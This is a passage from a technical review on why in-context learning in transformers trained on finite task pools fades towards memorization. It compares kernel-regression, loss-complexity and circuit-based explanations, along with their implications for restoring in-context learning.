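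$$\hat\beta_{\text{mem}}=\frac{\sum_t w_t\,\beta_t}{\sum_t w_t},\qquad w_t=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\sum_{i}(y_i-\beta_t\cdot x_i)^2\Big),$$

where ε² is the variance of the noise. The generalizing predictor ignores the pool and fits the context directly by ridge regression, which is least squares with a slight pull towards zero:

$$\hat\beta_{\text{gen}}=\Big(\sum_i x_ix_i^{\top}+\epsilon^2 I\Big)^{-1}\sum_i y_ix_i .$$

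Both predictors read the context, but only ridge regression works for tasks outside the pool.

Consider a one-dimensional example in which the pool contains only the slopes 1 and −1, every input is 1 or −1, and ε² is 0.25. The network sees eight noiseless examples of a new slope, 0.5. Both predictors depend only on the sum *S* of the products *x_i y_i*, which is 4. Ridge regression estimates the slope as *S*/(8 + ε²), or about 0.48. The memorizing predictor's estimate simplifies to tanh(*S*/ε²), which is almost exactly 1, the nearest slope in the pool.

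### The fade in regression

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on pools of 1 to 32,768 tasks, with eight-dimensional inputs and 16 examples per sequence. They credit Panwar and colleagues with first seeing the fade in this setting.

With 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose to that of the memorizing predictor. In runs of 150,000 steps, the loss was lowest after about 2,600 steps with 16 tasks and 14,700 with 128. With 182 or 256 tasks the loss rose only part of the way, and with 362 or more the networks stayed close to ridge regression until training ended. Training used no weight penalty, so the fade in regression can happen without one.

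### A fade in models that cannot form circuits

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) explains this rise and fall with kernel regression. A kernel is a fixed formula for how similar two inputs are, and the model predicts by combining its training outputs according to that similarity. This is equivalent to learning only how much weight to give each feature in a very long, fixed list of input features, and the model has no attention heads.

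Their argument runs as follows:

1. The kernels they studied learn simple functions first. Here, simple means a polynomial of low degree, where the degree is the number of input values multiplied together.
2. All training sequences come from the pool, so the function the model is learning is always the memorizing predictor. Turnbull and Simon split this predictor into polynomials of increasing degree. The degree-one part uses only the average task in the pool. The main degree-three part multiplies *x_i*, *y_i* and the final input, and adds up the results. The parts that memorize have degree five and above, and depend on finer statistics of the pool, such as its skew.
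3. The parts up to degree three roughly amount to ridge regression. Ridge regression is ideal when tasks come from a Gaussian distribution, and a mean and a covariance describe such a distribution completely, so the finer statistics play no role in it.
4. As training examples accumulate, the model therefore predicts from the average task, then handles any task, and finally drifts towards the nearest task in the pool.

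On this view, a model with ICL has simply underfitted the memorizing predictor, and ICL fades when the fit improves. In the one-dimensional example, ridge regression is a straight line in *S*, and it is in fact the straight line with the lowest average error on the two trained slopes. The tanh curve bends that line towards 1 and −1. The bend slightly improves predictions for the trained slopes and ruins them for 0.5. (The example illustrates only the algebra, because Turnbull and Simon's formula for learning speed fails in one dimension.)

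The degree-three stage is only an approximation to ridge regression. For a true task *β* in *d* dimensions, and a pool whose average is μ, the model's estimate is on average

$$\mu+\frac{L}{L+d+1}(\beta-\mu).$$

It covers 64 percent of the distance from the average task to the true one with 16 examples in eight dimensions, and 96 percent with 96 examples in three dimensions.

Running exact kernel regression until it memorized would have taken too much computation. With 16 tasks, the measured errors matched the theory up to 50,000 sequences, but the theory predicted full memorization only far beyond that. Turnbull and Simon therefore also trained random-feature networks, two-layer networks whose first layer stays at its random starting values. With eight tasks, the error on new tasks fell below that of the ideal memorizing predictor after 100,000 to 1 million sequences. It began to rise after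 about 10 million, as the network learned the degree-five part. The fade therefore occurs even when training changes only the output weights.

They also trained a random-feature network on just four tasks in three dimensions, chosen to average zero and vary equally in every direction. The network handled new tasks almost perfectly and had not started to memorize after about 800 million sequences. This was a single run, but pools this small normally lead straight to memorization. Turnbull and Simon conclude that large pools help mainly because a large random sample looks more Gaussian.

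### The test on transformers

A transformer learns its own features, so the theory might not apply to it. To test this, Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on three kinds of pool. Each pool had 256 tasks, an average of exactly zero and the same variance in every direction. The pools differed in their finer statistics, especially kurtosis, a fourth-order measure of how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. In one dimension, with a variance of 1, kurtosis is the average fourth power minus 3, so the pool of slopes 1 and −1 has a kurtosis of −2.

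| Pool | Overall skew | Overall kurtosis | Result over 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | About 1.6 | 5.2 to 5.7 | Generalized, then memorized |
| Symmetric, kurtosis reduced | 0 | 2.4 | Generalized for longer, then began to memorize |
| Symmetric, kurtosis removed | 0 | 0.002 or less | Generalized throughout |

A symmetric pool contains the negative of every task, which eliminates skew. The random pool had skew as well as more kurtosis, so either could explain its earlier memorization. The comparison between the symmetric pools is cleaner and gives the order the theory predicts. All three pools had the same number of tasks, so task count can't explain the difference.

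This is good evidence that transformers also memorize using the pool's finer statistics. It is weaker evidence against separate circuits, because a memorizing circuit that relied on those statistics would presumably also form later if they were faint. The experiment also concerns prevention rather than restoration, since each transformer trained on its pool from the beginning.

### A tradeoff between loss and complexity

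*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* explains the fade through a change in the balance between the two ideal predictors. The paper covers regression, classification and a simpler task with urns. Each urn contains balls of several types in fixed proportions, and the network predicts the next ball from a series of earlier draws from the same urn. It can count the balls drawn so far, which works for any urn, or identify which training urn they came from and use the proportions it memorized for that urn.

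A one-layer transformer learned this task without forming induction heads, yet it still shifted from counting to recall when the number of urns was in an intermediate range. The fade therefore doesn't always require the loss of an induction circuit, although that may be how it happens in some networks.

The paper's model treats the network's prediction as a weighted average, *pM* + (1 − *p*)*G*, of the memorizing predictor *M* and the generalizing predictor *G*. The weight *p* depends on the amount of training *N*:

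$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K .$$

Δ*L* is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on training data, and Δ*K* is a penalty for its greater complexity. To estimate complexity, the team compressed the code and stored data that each predictor needs and measured the size of the smallest file. Early in training Δ*K* dominates and the network generalizes. Later, the lower loss outweighs it. The two predictors have equal weight at

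$$N^*=\left(\frac{\Delta K}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity penalty would make ICL last four times as long.

The team fitted only three numbers in each setting: γ, α and a power that scales the complexity. The resulting formula predicted the networks' outputs closely, including for combinations of training time and pool size left out of the fit. In regression it explained 97 percent of the variation on average. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* had earlier described networks as mixtures of four predictors, but it fitted the weights separately for every condition. Predicting the weights from three numbers is much less likely to succeed by chance than fitting them separately.

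But the formula describes outputs, and the team fitted it on sequences from training tasks. A *p* close to 1 therefore doesn't show whether the generalizing predictor is gone or still present but overridden.

Carroll and colleagues arrived at a similar tradeoff from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. In that theory, the cost of a solution after *n* samples is approximately

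$$n\,\ell+\lambda\ln n ,$$

where ℓ is its loss and λ is its complexity, roughly the effective number of parameters. The first term grows faster, so a simple solution can be preferable at first and a more accurate one must win eventually.

To estimate λ, the team randomly perturbed the trained weights and measured how much the loss increased. Among networks that ended up memorizing, λ was higher for larger pools, and it overtook the value for ridge regression at about the pool size where the fade first appeared. Both results fit the explanation, but λ unexpectedly stopped rising beyond 32 tasks. The networks trained on these larger pools may have only partly implemented the memorizing predictor.

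They also used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary, to compare the outputs of all their networks throughout training. The second direction roughly separated ridge regression from memorization. Networks with intermediate pools first moved towards ridge regression and then away from it. Random drift can produce similar curves in this analysis, so the team trusted the pattern only because the loss on new tasks changed direction at the same time.

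If, as this explanation holds, more training always favors the more accurate solution, then networks should eventually stop using ridge regression with any finite pool. Yet Carroll and colleagues' networks never did with 362 tasks or more. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may have had too little capacity or training, or may have become less able to change. Gibson and colleagues, whose networks predicted sequences from random processes, favor a capacity limit. In their networks, the general strategy lasted longer as the pool size approached a threshold, roughly in proportion to the inverse square of the remaining distance. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reports a slow drift towards memorization even with large pools. It is therefore unclear whether a large enough pool prevents the fade or only postpones it beyond the end of the experiment.

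### What each explanation implies for restoration

The papers by Turnbull and Simon and by Carroll and colleagues, and the paper on the weighted-average model, include no attempts to restore ICL, so the predictions here are inferences from their explanations.

If the part of the network that performs ICL is still present but outweighed by a competing part, as in the early stage of Nguyen and Reddy's additive model, then switching off the competing part should restore ICL immediately and at nearly full strength.

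If the fade is a change in the balance between two predictors, new training data could shift the balance back, but the formula suggests that this would be slower the longer the network has trained. If α is 0.5, the network has trained for four times *N*\*, and the new data favor the generalizing predictor as strongly as the old data favored memorization, the network would need another five times *N*\* to return to an equal balance. This estimate assumes that the network can still compute both predictions.

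If ICL fades because training adds terms, the degree-three part that performs ICL is still in the final model, and restoring ICL means removing the higher-degree parts, which memorize. A weight penalty should do this in kernel regression. With a penalty, the model learns a fraction λ/(λ + ζ) of each part, where λ now stands for how readily the kernel learns that part and ζ increases with the penalty. If λ is 100 for the degree-three part and 1 for the higher-degree parts, a penalty that sets ζ to 10 would keep 91 percent of the degree-three part and 9 percent of the others.

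In kernel regression, unusually, where training ends depends on the data and the penalty but not on the starting point, because the features are fixed and the loss has no separate minima. Anything that prevents the fade should therefore also reverse it, although the memorizing terms might take as long to disappear as they took to form.

In the scalar version of Singh and colleagues' model of ICL and CIWL, by contrast, data that would have preserved ICL do not restore it once the network has lost it. Researchers could test these competing predictions by letting a regression transformer memorize a random pool and then switching it to a pool without kurtosis. A fresh network trained on the second pool would serve as the control.

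The best evidence is the edit by Bernstein and colleagues, which recovered about half of the lost performance by keeping only the weight directions to which the output is most sensitive on average. This average favors directions that help with many tasks over those that serve a single memorized task. In a model with fixed features and squared error, the most sensitive directions are the ones that kernel regression learns first, so the edit would remove what is learned later.

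The recovery therefore fits Turnbull and Simon's explanation, but it fits an outvoted predictor equally well, because removing memorized material from an MLP would help in either case. Half of what was lost did not return, perhaps because the general solution had deteriorated or only because the edit was imprecise.

### The reply from networks with known circuits

In Singh and colleagues' classification network, specific first-layer heads changed what they attended to, and the network could not perform ICL without their earlier role. Describing the network's outputs as a changing mixture might be accurate, but it would leave out that one component of the mixture was gone by the end.

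Gibson and colleagues' task is much more like regression, and their networks also changed internally. When the team replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average, the set of connections that mattered for the general strategy differed from the set that mattered for recall. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* had modeled outputs on the same kind of task as a smooth mixture, so a smooth change in outputs is compatible with substantial internal rewiring.

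Gibson and colleagues also found that in a simplified model with a suitable architecture, the type of circuit that performs recall could carry out the general strategy too. The two strategies therefore don't always need different kinds of circuit, even though the trained transformers used different ones.

The kernel theory covers only linear regression with Gaussian inputs. Turnbull and Simon expect the idea to apply more widely but did not try to show this, and Omniglot differs from regression in a way that matters for their argument. In regression, the two ideal predictors, ridge regression and the memorizing predictor, disagree on training sequences. The memorizing predictor has the lower error, so a model that keeps improving its fit must eventually move away from ridge regression.

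Copying and recall give the same answer on every Omniglot training sequence, so fitting the training data better does not in itself favor recall. Something else, such as imprecise matching, has to give stored labels an advantage.
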